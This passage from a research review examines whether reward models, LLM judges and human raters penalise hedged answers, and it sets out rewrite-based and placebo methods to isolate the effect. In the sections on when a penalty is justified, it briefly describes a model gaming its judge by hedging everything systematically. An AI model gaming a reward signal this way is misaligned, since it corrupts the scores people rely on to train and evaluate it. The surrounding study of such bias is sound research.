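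The penalty therefore doesn't require one particular phrase at the start of the answer. But nearly all these experiments use questions with a known answer, a limitation that Fein and colleagues acknowledge for their own study. For a question about next year's house prices, "The answer is" would be a flaw, and a hedge might raise the score. Their answers were also very short. A hedge makes up much less of a 300-word response, so its effect could be smaller there.

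### Higher scores for hedged image descriptions

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) found an effect of the opposite sign. They took 96 responses to questions about images, all from the same model, and rewrote them with fixed rules. Three LLM judges (Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) scored both versions. All three judges gave the rewritten versions significantly higher scores, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on averages between 2.1 and 2.4. Two of the judges also marked three fewer of the rewritten versions as hallucinated (describing things the image does not show), and the third marked one fewer.

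However, besides adding hedges, the rewriting put "Based on the visual information in the image" at the start and a filler sentence at the end. In one example, "No one is sitting on the bench. It is empty" grows from 10 words to 34. Changing "is" to "appears to be" accounts for only four of the 24 extra words. The experiment estimates the combined effect of all these changes, and the hedges could even have lowered the scores while the other changes raised them.

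Liang and colleagues also examined VLFeedback, a dataset of image questions with responses rated by GPT-4V. They kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 15%. The preferred responses contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. This gap came mainly from preferred responses having more hedges each, since 60.6% of them had at least one hedge, compared with 55.5% of rejected responses. The word list includes "suggesting" and "indicating", which often introduce an inference and need not express doubt, but the ratio is still 1.44 without them.

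Matching on length leaves other confounders. Twelve models wrote the responses, and the models that hedge more may also describe images more accurately. There is some evidence against this explanation. When Liang and colleagues relabelled pairs using a measure of how well the image supports each response, the preferred responses had only 1.02 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. If hedged responses won because they were more accurate, this measure should have favoured them too, provided that it captures accuracy.

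An association alone can affect training. The researchers trained a model on the GPT-4V preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a language model towards preferred responses without a separate reward model. Afterwards, the model produced 2.3 times as many hedges. This count isn't adjusted for length, so longer responses may account for part of the increase.

Several differences could explain why the sign changes:

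- **The share of wrong answers.** The judges marked 56% to 64% of the original image descriptions as hallucinated. A hedge should raise the score of a wrong answer, so a positive average may be appropriate here. The text-based reward models are the ones that depart from the proposed ranking.
- **The kind of hedge.** "There appears to be a dog" comments on what is visible, while "I'm not entirely sure" comments on the speaker's competence. The first is normal in a careful description.
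- **The scoring criterion.** These judges were looking for unsupported claims, and a hedged claim is a weaker claim. A reward model trained on general preferences has no such instruction.

LLM judges cannot be the whole explanation, because they also penalised hedges in text. A useful experiment would apply the hedging rules, without the introduction or filler, to descriptions that people have already classified as right or wrong. If the share of wrong answers explains the sign of the effect, scores should rise for the wrong descriptions and fall for the right ones.

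### When is a penalty justified?

Suppose a hedge lowers the score of a right answer by a points and raises the score of a wrong answer by b points. If a language model's answer has probability q of being right, hedging changes its expected score by

$$(1-q)\,b - q\,a$$

which is positive only when q is below b/(a + b). With a = b = 1, hedging pays when the answer is more likely wrong than right. Some penalty on right answers is therefore necessary, because without it a model could hedge everything at no cost.

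The results for text-based reward models correspond to a negative b, meaning that the hedge lowers scores on wrong answers too. Hedging then never raises the expected score, whatever the value of q, and training on such scores discourages hedges even on answers that are almost certainly wrong. If a judge instead scores hedged answers higher whether they are right or wrong, hedging always raises the expected score, and a uniform penalty can correct for that. *ClaimDiff-RL* uses such a penalty to stop a captioning model from gaming the judge by hedging systematically. The penalty applies only above a number of hedges that grows with the caption's length, so occasional doubt in a long description is not penalized.

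Suppose a scorer already takes a points off a right answer for hedging and adds b points to a wrong answer for hedging. Subtracting another k points for every hedge means that hedging raises the expected score only when the answer's chance of being right is below (b − k)/(a + b), rather than b/(a + b). With a = b = 1 and k = 0.5, that cut-off falls from 50% to 25%.

How well the hedges match the errors also matters. Ulmer and colleagues examined five commercial language models and found that their use of hedges and strengtheners ranged from perfect to the opposite of what correctness called for. A penalty on hedging removes a useful warning when hedges accompany errors, but readers lose little when hedges are unrelated to correctness, because they learn nothing from them.

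The alternative is to make the effect of expressed confidence depend on the response's quality. Leng and colleagues propose two methods, one of which trains the reward model further on responses with confidence ratings. The model learns to score high confidence above low confidence on the better response of a pair, and to do the reverse on the worse one. In one of their tests, on mathematics problems, this reduced the average mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

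The second method leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence rating from the response, computes the score r̂ of what remains, and then uses

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

where Δ is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a response one point above the average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points and a confidence of 0.2 subtracts 0.6. For a response one point below the average, the signs are reversed.

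This rule treats an above-average score as a sign that the answer is good. But Bradley–Terry scores are not comparable across prompts, and the running average mixes scores from many prompts. So a wrong answer could get a bonus for confidence if responses to its prompt generally score high. Comparing each response with others to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

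## Can rewriting isolate hedging when the rewrite changes other things too?

Adding a fixed prefix such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" tests only one way of hedging, and most real hedges sit inside sentences. For example, an answer might say, "The fever will probably pass in a few days, though it might be worth calling a doctor if it doesn't." An editor can simply delete "probably", but removing "might" means choosing between "it is worth calling a doctor" and "call a doctor", which are different pieces of advice. Editing from a word list can't handle such choices, and having people edit thousands of responses is slow and expensive, so researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting.

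Language models asked to change one feature of a text rarely change only that feature. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten film reviews, it also removed leftover HTML tags, and its rewrites in general were better formatted and slightly more formal than the originals. In another example, a chatbot had said it was "not sure" it understood and asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". Told to make the sentiment of this reply positive, GPT-4o wrote "Certainly!" and explained what the company Task Rabbit does, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. Because the rewrite also deleted an admission of uncertainty and supplied an answer, we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed.

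### Comparing two rewrites

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), deals with this problem by rewriting every response twice. Let R(y) be the score of response y. The prompt stays the same throughout, so the notation leaves it out. Let Re(y, t) be a rewrite of y that is hedged if t = 1 and unhedged if t = 0. With n₁ hedged and n₀ unhedged responses, the naive estimate is

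$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,T_i=1} R(y_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,T_i=0} R(y_i)$$

This is the raw difference, which was −3.4 in the table of 1,000 responses when the true effect was −1. A single rewrite allows a comparison within each response instead:

$$\hat{\tau}_i^{\text{single}} = \begin{cases} R(y_i) - R(\text{Re}(y_i, 0)) & \text{if } T_i = 1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y_i, 1)) - R(y_i) & \text{if } T_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

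Both texts answer the same question, so question difficulty cancels out. But only one of them has been through the rewriter, so the estimate also includes the effect of any other change the rewriter makes.

In an invented example, a hedged response that also has typos scores −7.6. A rewrite that removes the hedge and fixes the typos scores −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, an apparent penalty of two points for hedging. A second rewrite puts the hedge back but leaves the typos fixed, and it also scores −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is 0, so the whole apparent penalty came from the typos.

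RATE makes this second comparison for every response:

$$\hat{\tau}_i^{\text{double}} = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y_i, 0)) & \text{if } T_i = 1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y_i, 1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 1), 0)) & \text{if } T_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

Applied to hedging, the full algorithm is:

1. Label each response as hedged or unhedged, with a classifier if necessary.
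2. Rewrite it to the opposite state.
3. Rewrite the result back to the original state.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the unhedged score from the hedged one.
5. Average these differences over the responses that were hedged to begin with (the ATT) and over those that were not (the ATU).
6. Average the ATT and ATU, weighted by n₁ and n₀, to get the ATE.

The estimate doesn't use the original response's score. For a judge that compares two responses directly, step 4 becomes a single query with both rewrites. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

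The second rewrite can change the estimate a great deal. For the attribute of length, Reber and colleagues list eight randomly chosen responses from ELI5, a dataset of long-form answers to questions, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. One response, a rough list of the advantages of solid-state drives, scored 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and when GPT-4o shortened that version, the result scored 0.163. About three quarters of the gain remained after the extra length was gone. Across the eight responses, the estimated effect of length averages 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. Eight responses are far too few for a reliable estimate, but Reber and colleagues also report large differences between the two methods on full datasets.

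### What the theorem assumes

The proof that RATE works treats a response as a combination of the treatment T, the properties Z that a rewrite doesn't change (such as topic and language), and the properties ξ that it may change (such as grammar and word choice). It then makes two assumptions.

The first is that the score is a sum of two parts, one of which depends on T and Z and the other on ξ:

$$R(y(T, Z, \xi)) = A(T, Z) + B(\xi)$$

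The second is that every rewrite draws its new ξ from the same distribution, whatever text the rewriter starts with and whichever way it has to change the treatment. For a response that was hedged originally, the expected difference between the two rewrites is then

$$\big(A(1, Z) + E[B(\tilde{\xi})]\big) - \big(A(0, Z) + E[B(\tilde{\xi})]\big) = A(1, Z) - A(0, Z)$$

which is exactly the effect of hedging on that response. The same argument works for unhedged responses. The theorem states that if scores are bounded, responses are independent draws from one population, and that population contains both hedged and unhedged responses, then RATE's estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are unbiased. Their typical error also shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many responses.

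The rewriter's side effects can be large as long as they are the same on average in both directions. The effect of hedging can also vary with anything in Z, including whether the answer is right, but it must not vary with ξ. Suppose a reward model subtracts 1 point for "I think" in a casual answer but only 0.4 points in a polished one. Both of RATE's rewrites are polished, so RATE would estimate the effect as −0.4 even for a dataset of casual answers. This may not matter much in practice, since the responses that reward models score in training are usually polished already.

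The theorem also assumes that Z stays fixed, which it didn't in the Task Rabbit example. GPT-4o's second rewrite kept the explanation of the service, so the two rewrites are comparable with each other, but neither is a version of the original reply.

### Tests with planted correlations

To check RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model. The classifier is very accurate at scoring how positive a text is, so they assumed that a film review's length has almost no effect on its score. They built eleven datasets of about 9,000 reviews each. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. Over the other ten, the share of long reviews rose step by step to 100% among the positive reviews and fell to zero among the negative ones.

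The naive estimate of the effect of length became large as the correlation grew, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. The naive error is unavoidable in the last dataset, because comparing long reviews with short ones means comparing positive reviews with negative ones. Adjusting for sentiment would be impossible there, since the dataset has no short positive reviews and overlap fails completely. Rewriting avoids this problem by producing the missing texts.

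In a similar test with ArmoRM, the researchers took 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of several attributes, and made helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity. The naive estimate of the effect of helpfulness rose with the correlation. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and the double rewrite's estimate varied less.

These tests are good evidence that RATE removes confounding in the original data, but weaker evidence about errors in the rewriting. If GPT-4o added the same unwanted change every time it made a response more helpful, the estimate would be stable across all eleven datasets because it would be wrong by the same amount in each. The DistilBERT test could reveal such an error only if the unwanted change affected the classifier's score.

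On real reward models, RATE and the naive method often disagreed. For FsfairX, an open reward model, RATE gave a smaller estimate of the preference for long responses than the naive comparison did, and Reber and colleagues suspect that earlier reports of its length bias were exaggerated for this reason. The company NCSOFT built another reward model to correct several of FsfairX's suspected biases. By RATE's estimates, this removed the remaining length bias but introduced a penalty for complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and no penalty for complexity.

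### Adding hedges and removing them are different jobs

Hedging, which Reber and colleagues did not test, may violate the second assumption because the side effects of a rewrite may depend on its direction. A model asked to add hedges tends to lengthen the text, inserting "I think" and perhaps also a sentence such as "There are several factors to consider here." When asked to remove hedges, it tends to shorten the text and may cut useful qualifications too.

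Suppose the true effect of a hedge is −1 point for every response, and any rewrite adds 2 points by tidying up the text. Rewrites that add hedges also add 15 words of filler, and rewrites that remove hedges also remove 15. The reward model adds 0.04 points per word, so 15 words are worth 0.6 points.

| | Hedged responses (ATT) | Unhedged responses (ATU) |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −1.0 | −1.0 |
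| Single rewrite | −2.4 | +1.6 |
| Double rewrite | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The double rewrite removes all 2 points for tidying but leaves the 0.6 points for filler. Its ATT and ATU estimates agree despite this remaining error, so their agreement doesn't show that the rewriting went well. If the reward model gave lower scores for extra words, as the newer models tested by Fein and colleagues apparently do, the error would go the other way and hedging would look worse than it is.

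Tone can cause the same problem. A rewriter may make a response more polite when it adds hedges, since the two often go together in the text it learned from. For example, the preferred responses in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* have more hedges and more words, but they are also more polite, and in 41% of pairs only the preferred one has an exclamation mark. A reward model became more sensitive to hedges after training on these pairs, with the correlation between its score margins and the difference in hedge words rising from 0.07 to 0.26.

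The order of the rewrites can also bias the estimates. The version rewritten twice is hedged if the original response was hedged, and unhedged if it was not. If a second pass adds δ points whatever the instruction, the ATT is too high by δ and the ATU is too low by δ. These errors cancel in the ATE when the groups are of equal size, but the gap between the ATT and ATU is off by 2δ, which would be easy to mistake for a real difference between the two kinds of response.

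There is some evidence that removing a feature is harder than adding one. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scores one response above another. Each explanation names a behaviour, such as answering the question directly before giving context. A second language model tests the explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score.

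He and colleagues compared three ways of making these edits on 50 pairs of responses. The first was a plain instruction to add or remove the behaviour. The second was their own method, in which a language model checks that the behaviour is clearly stronger in the higher-scoring response and copies out up to five short phrases that express it. The rewriter then edits around those phrases. The third was a random edit, used as a baseline. Two language models rated every edit from 1 (failed) to 10 (made only the intended change), and the table shows both ratings.

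| Method | Adding the behaviour | Removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 9.4 and 9.4 | 8.0 and 8.4 |
| Phrases located first | 9.6 and 9.5 | 9.3 and 9.2 |
| Random edit | 3.2 and 3.3 | 1.8 and 4.2 |

With a plain instruction, edits that removed a behaviour scored 1.0 to 1.4 points lower than edits that added one. Locating the phrases before editing reduced the gap to about 0.3 points. Some of the improvement may come from the check, which discards behaviours that are hard to identify. GPT-5-mini wrote the edits and was also one of the two raters, though the other rater largely agreed with it.

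High ratings don't guarantee clean edits, either. In one of the examples He and colleagues selected, the response to a question about what people use for entertainment is "FM system". An edit meant to add the source of the information produced "According to the statement, FM systems." The score rose by 1.2 points, but the edit had also corrected "system" to "systems" and added a full stop.

Even with these precautions, edits in both directions moved the score as expected for only 38% to 48% of the explanations, depending on the reward model and the explaining model. Requiring both directions to work is a strict test that is also useful for hedging. If adding hedges lowers scores but removing them doesn't raise scores, the cause may be something that happens only when the rewriter adds text.

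### A placebo for the extra words

Medical trials compare a drug with a placebo because taking any pill can have an effect. *Compared to What?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models: they may react to any change in their input, so researchers should compare the edit they care about with one that preserves the meaning. This matters most for measures that count how often an output changes, because random reactions can only raise that count. Random reactions cancel out in an average score difference, but a consistent reaction to longer or tidier text remains.

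Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used a placebo to test a different habit of language models, the construction "X rather than Y". They wanted to know whether reward models encourage it. For 424 sentences from research papers, they prepared three versions:

- the original sentence;
- the sentence without its "rather than Y" clause;
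- a control in which a clause with no contrast, of the same length to within one word, replaces "rather than Y".

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the control clauses. Four Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models then scored each version as a reply to a user who gave the previous sentence of the paper and asked for the next one.

| Reward model | Original minus deleted | Control minus deleted | Original minus control |
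|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

The first column shows the effect that a simple deletion test would measure. Between 54% and 70% of that effect also appears with the control clause, so most of it is a preference for having some clause there. The remaining effect is statistically significant for all four models. Zamaraeva and colleagues also had a language model rate the sentiment of each version, and the difference between original and control remained when they held sentiment fixed. But each sentence had only one control clause, so the remaining effect could come from what Y says as well as from the contrast. In the 90 sentences from 2019 papers, the remaining effect was clear for only two of the four models.

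The same design works for hedging with almost no changes. Neutral words of equal length replace the hedges, as in the padded version of the Canberra answer. The hedged score minus the neutral score then excludes the effect of length, the neutral score minus the unhedged score is the effect of adding words, and the two differences add up to the total effect. Choosing neutral words takes some care, because a phrase like "as a matter of fact" expresses certainty and would make the hedge look worse by comparison.

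A length regression like the one Dubois and colleagues used takes less work, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models. On one task, all the models preferred longer texts, but their accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of their raw accuracy. The method fails when an edit always changes the length by the same amount, as swapping one pronoun for another did in that study and as adding a seven-word prefix does. Free rewrites vary in length, but the longer ones may also contain more hedges, and the regression would then attribute part of the hedging effect to length. A placebo clause avoids both problems.

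### When a hedge turns into vagueness

A rewriter told to make text less certain can also make it less specific. It might change "Exercise reduces visceral fat" to "Exercise may reduce visceral fat", which is a hedge, or to "Exercise supports overall health", which is vague but not hedged. The difference matters because reward models seem to give vague text higher scores.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied vagueness along with length, list formatting, jargon and flattery. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. Following RATE, they compared the two rewrites. Four reward models scored them, and three people voted on which was better.

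The reward models scored the vaguer version higher in about 61% of pairs, and their rankings differed from the human majority's in more than half. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7%. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. So if a rewriter makes answers vaguer or longer when it adds hedges, reward models like these may raise the score for the added vagueness or length, which could hide a real penalty for hedging in the average.

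The vagueness pairs also differ in unintended ways. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled points such as "Data Utilization" and "Technological Approaches". The same reward models scored the more structured response higher in 89.5% of the formatting pairs, so formatting may explain part of their apparent preference for vagueness. The two instructions to GPT-4o also weren't exact opposites, because one was to touch on a wider range of topics and the other was to go deeper into a single topic at about the same length. Controlling for length is sensible, but the answers may differ in breadth and depth as much as in how vague or specific their wording is.

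In every pair, the version with the feature had been rewritten once and the version without it twice, so an effect of the second rewrite would not cancel out, as it can in RATE's full average.

With 100 pairs per feature, only large effects can be distinguished from noise. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on examples in which the exaggerated response is labeled as the worse one. The preference for vagueness fell by 29.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.5 to 43.2). The preference for flattery fell by 7.9 points, but its interval runs from a fall of 22.8 to a rise of 6.9.

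### A rewrite protocol for hedging

The following protocol combines RATE with these controls to estimate the effect of hedging on a reward model's scores. The pairs it produces can later serve as a benchmark for estimates from logged data.

**1. The study should define which hedges count.** It should list the allowed types, such as "probably", "may", "I think" and "as far as I know", and exclude numerical confidence statements unless it is about them. In an example from He and colleagues, an edit expands "You can expect around 70% accuracy" from 6 words to 20 by claiming "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate, a figure that appears nowhere in the user's question. They list both this kind of precise uncertainty and assertive wording as things one reward model may reward. Mixing hedge types could therefore average out effects of opposite sign.

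**2. Choosing the responses.** The sample should include both hedged and unhedged responses from the population of interest, each marked right or wrong using an answer key. It should leave out responses with no clear level of confidence, such as poems and clarifying questions.

**3. Mark the words to edit.** These are all the hedges in a hedged response, or the claims that will receive a hedge in an unhedged one. A person should check a sample of the marks, because a missed hedge leaves the "unhedged" version partly hedged.

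**4. Rewrite there and back.** Use the same instruction in both directions except for the words "more" and "less":

> Make the marked claims sound [more/less] certain. Keep every fact, number, name and recommendation. Do not correct mistakes, change the format or tone, or add explanations. If the response is a question, do not answer it.

The rule that the rewriter must not answer questions comes from Reber and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o often answered a question it was supposed to rewrite. Their rewriter also didn't see the user's prompt. Including the prompt should help with hedging, because whether "it may rain" is a hedge or an accurate forecast depends on the question.

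**5. Writing the placebo**
The placebo is a copy of the unhedged rewrite with neutral words inserted where the hedged rewrite has hedges, so that the two match in length to within one word. Some responses should have at least two placebos, to check that the result doesn't depend on one choice of words.

**6. Checks can filter out bad rewrites.** The first checks can be automatic. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for making language-model judges more reliable, accepts a rewrite only if it meets limits on length and on word overlap with the original. For hedging, another check can confirm that all numbers and names are unchanged. A language model can then rate each version separately for confidence, politeness, specificity and correctness, without being told which version it is reading. Only confidence should differ. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) checks rewritten transcripts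 in a similar way, using a judge that scores confidence and sentiment in both versions and flags invented figures. But its judge is another copy of the rewriting model and may overlook the same mistakes, so a different model is a better choice.

When one version fails, the analyst should drop the whole set for that response. The analyst should also report how many sets failed and whether adding or removing hedges caused the failure, because the final average covers only the remaining responses. If long medical answers fail most often, the average is weak evidence about how hedging affects their scores.

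The seventh step is to compare the scores by computing the hedged-minus-unhedged and hedged-minus-placebo differences, separately for responses that were originally hedged and unhedged, and for right and wrong answers. This step also compares each original's score with that of its rewrite of the rewrite. Perfect rewriting would give both the same score, so the gap shows how much the rewriter's other changes affect the score. RATE can cancel a large gap, but the result then depends more heavily on the assumption that these side effects are equal in both directions.

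**8. The estimate needs enough responses.** If the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 2 points, 1,600 independent responses give a standard error of 2/√1,600 = 0.05 and a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.1. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so the interval calculation should treat each prompt as one unit.

In the invented example with 15 words of filler, this protocol would give −0.4 for hedged minus unhedged, +0.6 for placebo minus unhedged, and −1.0 for hedged minus placebo. An analyst with only the first figure might conclude that the reward model penalizes hedging only slightly. The placebo comparisons show that expressing doubt lowers the score by 1.0, and that the filler offsets 0.6 of that penalty.

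## Do human raters penalise hedging, and can an experiment show it?

In most tests on text, reward models give hedged answers lower scores. This doesn't show that the people whose choices trained those models also penalise hedging, because a reward model can learn a penalty that its annotators never applied. There is less evidence about the annotators themselves.

### What the annotators chose

Zhou and colleagues searched the preference data behind the OpenAssistant reward model and marked every response that contained a weakener (a hedge) or a strengthener. The data came from four sources: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and its summarisation feedback, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and the Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise dataset.

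| Response contains | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| a weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Both gaps are statistically significant. In direct pairings, annotators preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They also preferred plain texts to texts with strengtheners by 9%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

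Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, which rules out question difficulty as an explanation for the gap, but the raw rates aren't adjusted for correctness, which can explain it. Sadi and colleagues found that the error rate was 23.8 points higher for hedged answers than for unhedged ones. Suppose annotators ignore hedges completely and choose a right answer over a wrong one 70% of the time. They would still prefer the unhedged answer in 50 + 20 × 0.238 = 54.8% of pairs. If "9% less often" means a split of 54.5% to 45.5%, correctness alone would account for the whole gap.

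The three pairwise figures are also hard to reconcile. If the texts differed only in wording, hedged texts should lose to plain ones by about 17%, the sum of the other two figures, but they lose by 9%. Either the figures are noisy or the texts differ in other ways. Judging by its name, one of the four datasets is synthetic, so some of the choices may not be human.

### Trust and reliance

Most randomised studies of hedging measure something other than preference. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice to act on advice. A quality rating differs from both. For example, someone may rate "I think it's Canberra, but check" as an excellent answer and still check it before relying on it.

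Hedging has a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game about obscure capital cities, showing them only the beginning of an AI system's answer. Players relied on the answer about 90% of the time after a plain or confident opening, and chose to look it up about 90% of the time after a hedge. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave a similar task to 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, with half the questions in English. The Japanese speakers relied on hedged openings more often in Japanese than in English, so results from English-speaking raters may not carry over to other languages. Neither study shows that people penalise hedging, because looking up the answer is a sensible response to "I'm not sure" and is little evidence that the player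 thought the answer was bad.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied trust using complete texts. Each of 800 participants read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a scenario with an image. Some explanations were sound, and the others contained an error the researchers had planted. The researchers swapped words to give each explanation a randomly assigned tone: hedged ("might", "perhaps", "seems"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

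| Tone | Reported an error (all explanations) | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust, but the study can't rule out a modest one. Park and colleagues' confidence intervals imply that trust was 0.14 lower for hedged than for neutral wording, with a 95% interval for the difference from about −0.40 to +0.12. The neutral wording also included words such as "likely" and "suggests", which many lists of hedges would include. Confident wording made readers significantly less likely to report an error than neutral wording did. If hedging makes them more likely to report one, it could lower the rating of a flawed answer by leading readers to notice the flaw. But the rate of error reports differed by only 3.4 points between hedged and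 neutral wording, which is within the margin of error, and those reports include false alarms on sound explanations.

The effect of hedging also depends on which messages are hedged. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants judged moves in a puzzle that two partners were solving through messages. Hedged messages made moves seem less correct. When the researchers used the true outcomes to decide which messages to hedge, participants became better at telling right moves from wrong ones. Hedges based on the language model's own uncertainty didn't help in the same way. They appeared on 51% of turns, close to the 52% of moves that were wrong, but the hedged turns often weren't the ones with wrong moves.

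*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found just three papers on how AI systems communicate certainty. Their average sample was 151 people, and each paper varied certainty in a different way.

### Why random assignment is not enough

If researchers randomly give each rater a hedged or an unhedged response from the invented example, strict raters and experts are equally likely to receive either kind. But the hedged responses still answer harder questions, so the expected difference in ratings is still −3.4. Recruiting more raters would only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

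Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, split this difference into two parts. Let Z(1) stand for the other properties of hedged texts and Z(0) for those of unhedged texts, and let Y(t, z) be the rating of a text with hedging t and other properties z. Then

$$E[Y(1, Z(1)) - Y(0, Z(0))] = E[Y(1, Z(1)) - Y(1, Z(0))] + E[Y(1, Z(0)) - Y(0, Z(0))]$$

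The last term is the effect of the hedge alone, and the term before it is the effect of everything else that differs between the two sets of texts. If the hedged responses had the same mix of questions as the unhedged ones, their mean would be 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2. The split is therefore −3.4 = (3.8 − 6.2) + (6.2 − 7.2), or −2.4 from difficulty and −1 from the hedge. Random assignment of raters identifies only the total. To isolate the hedge's effect, researchers also have to control which texts the raters see.

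*But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbots, found that participants rated the advice as confident whether its wording was confident or tentative. This may not mean that readers overlook hedges, because some of the examples differ in ailment and disclaimer as well as tone, and either difference could hide an effect of the wording. One of the confident examples dismisses heartburn and adds a medical disclaimer, while one of the tentative ones puts a complaint down to "probably just eye strain or dehydration".

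### Building or matching the texts

One solution is to assemble texts from parts. Tierney and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fong and Grimmer created messages about protests in Hong Kong by randomly choosing features from a large set found in existing texts. For hedging, researchers could independently randomise whether each answer is hedged, correct, long and polite, so that hedging is unrelated to the other three on average. Features outside the list can still vary with hedging, for example if the hedged sentences are also clumsier. The number of versions also grows quickly: four two-way choices give 16 versions of every answer, and six give 64. Language models will rarely write some of these combinations, so the average effect may not apply to the responses people see.

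Researchers can instead curate existing texts. They list the properties that might confound the comparison, find hedged and unhedged texts that match on all of them, and randomly assign readers within the matched set. In the invented example, matching on difficulty would keep 100 hedged and 100 unhedged responses to easy questions, and the same numbers for hard ones. Hedged responses would average 5 and unhedged ones 6, giving the correct effect of −1, but 600 of the 1,000 responses would go unused. Matching on correctness, length and politeness as well would discard many more.

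The main advantage of this design is that a person or a model really wrote every text in the curated set. However, the researchers have to know what to match on, and the result covers only the kinds of response that occur both with and without hedges. If a language model always hedges its answers about drug interactions, for example, none of those answers will have a match.

### Choosing pairs from many drafts

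Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a language model to produce the candidates for matching. They wanted to know whether human feedback explains why language models overuse words such as "nuanced" and "underscore". First they compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before training on human preferences and one from after it, and gave every word a score based on how much its use had increased. The experiment then had four steps:

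1. GPT-4o reduced each of 50 medical abstracts to keywords.
2. The later Llama model wrote 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords.
3. The researchers kept those of 90 to 110 words and removed any with the most notorious AI words, such as "delve", which left 8,710.
4. For each original abstract they found the versions with the highest and lowest word scores, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps and similar lengths.

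Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire annotators in the Global South. Each person chose between the two versions in 20 pairs, with left and right in random order. After excluding nearly half the participants, mainly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 choices. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

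The evidence for this preference is weaker than the high significance they report. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although the choices concern only 30 pairs. Their regression allows for differences between pairs and between participants, but its z-value of 33.2 tests the share against 0% instead of the relevant 50%. Dividing the 52.4% share by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval is then 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes an even split.

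The two versions in a pair are also separate drafts from the same keywords, not edits of one text. They share a topic and length but can differ in sentence structure, emphasis or even claims, and Juzek and Ward acknowledge that these differences may have affected the choices. This would be a serious weakness in a study of hedging, because a model's uncertainty about a claim may affect whether it includes the claim as well as how it words it. The most hedged of 500 drafts is therefore likely to contain different claims from the least hedged. However, the design is inexpensive and produces fluent text with a natural range of hedges.

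### Telling a language model to sound unsure

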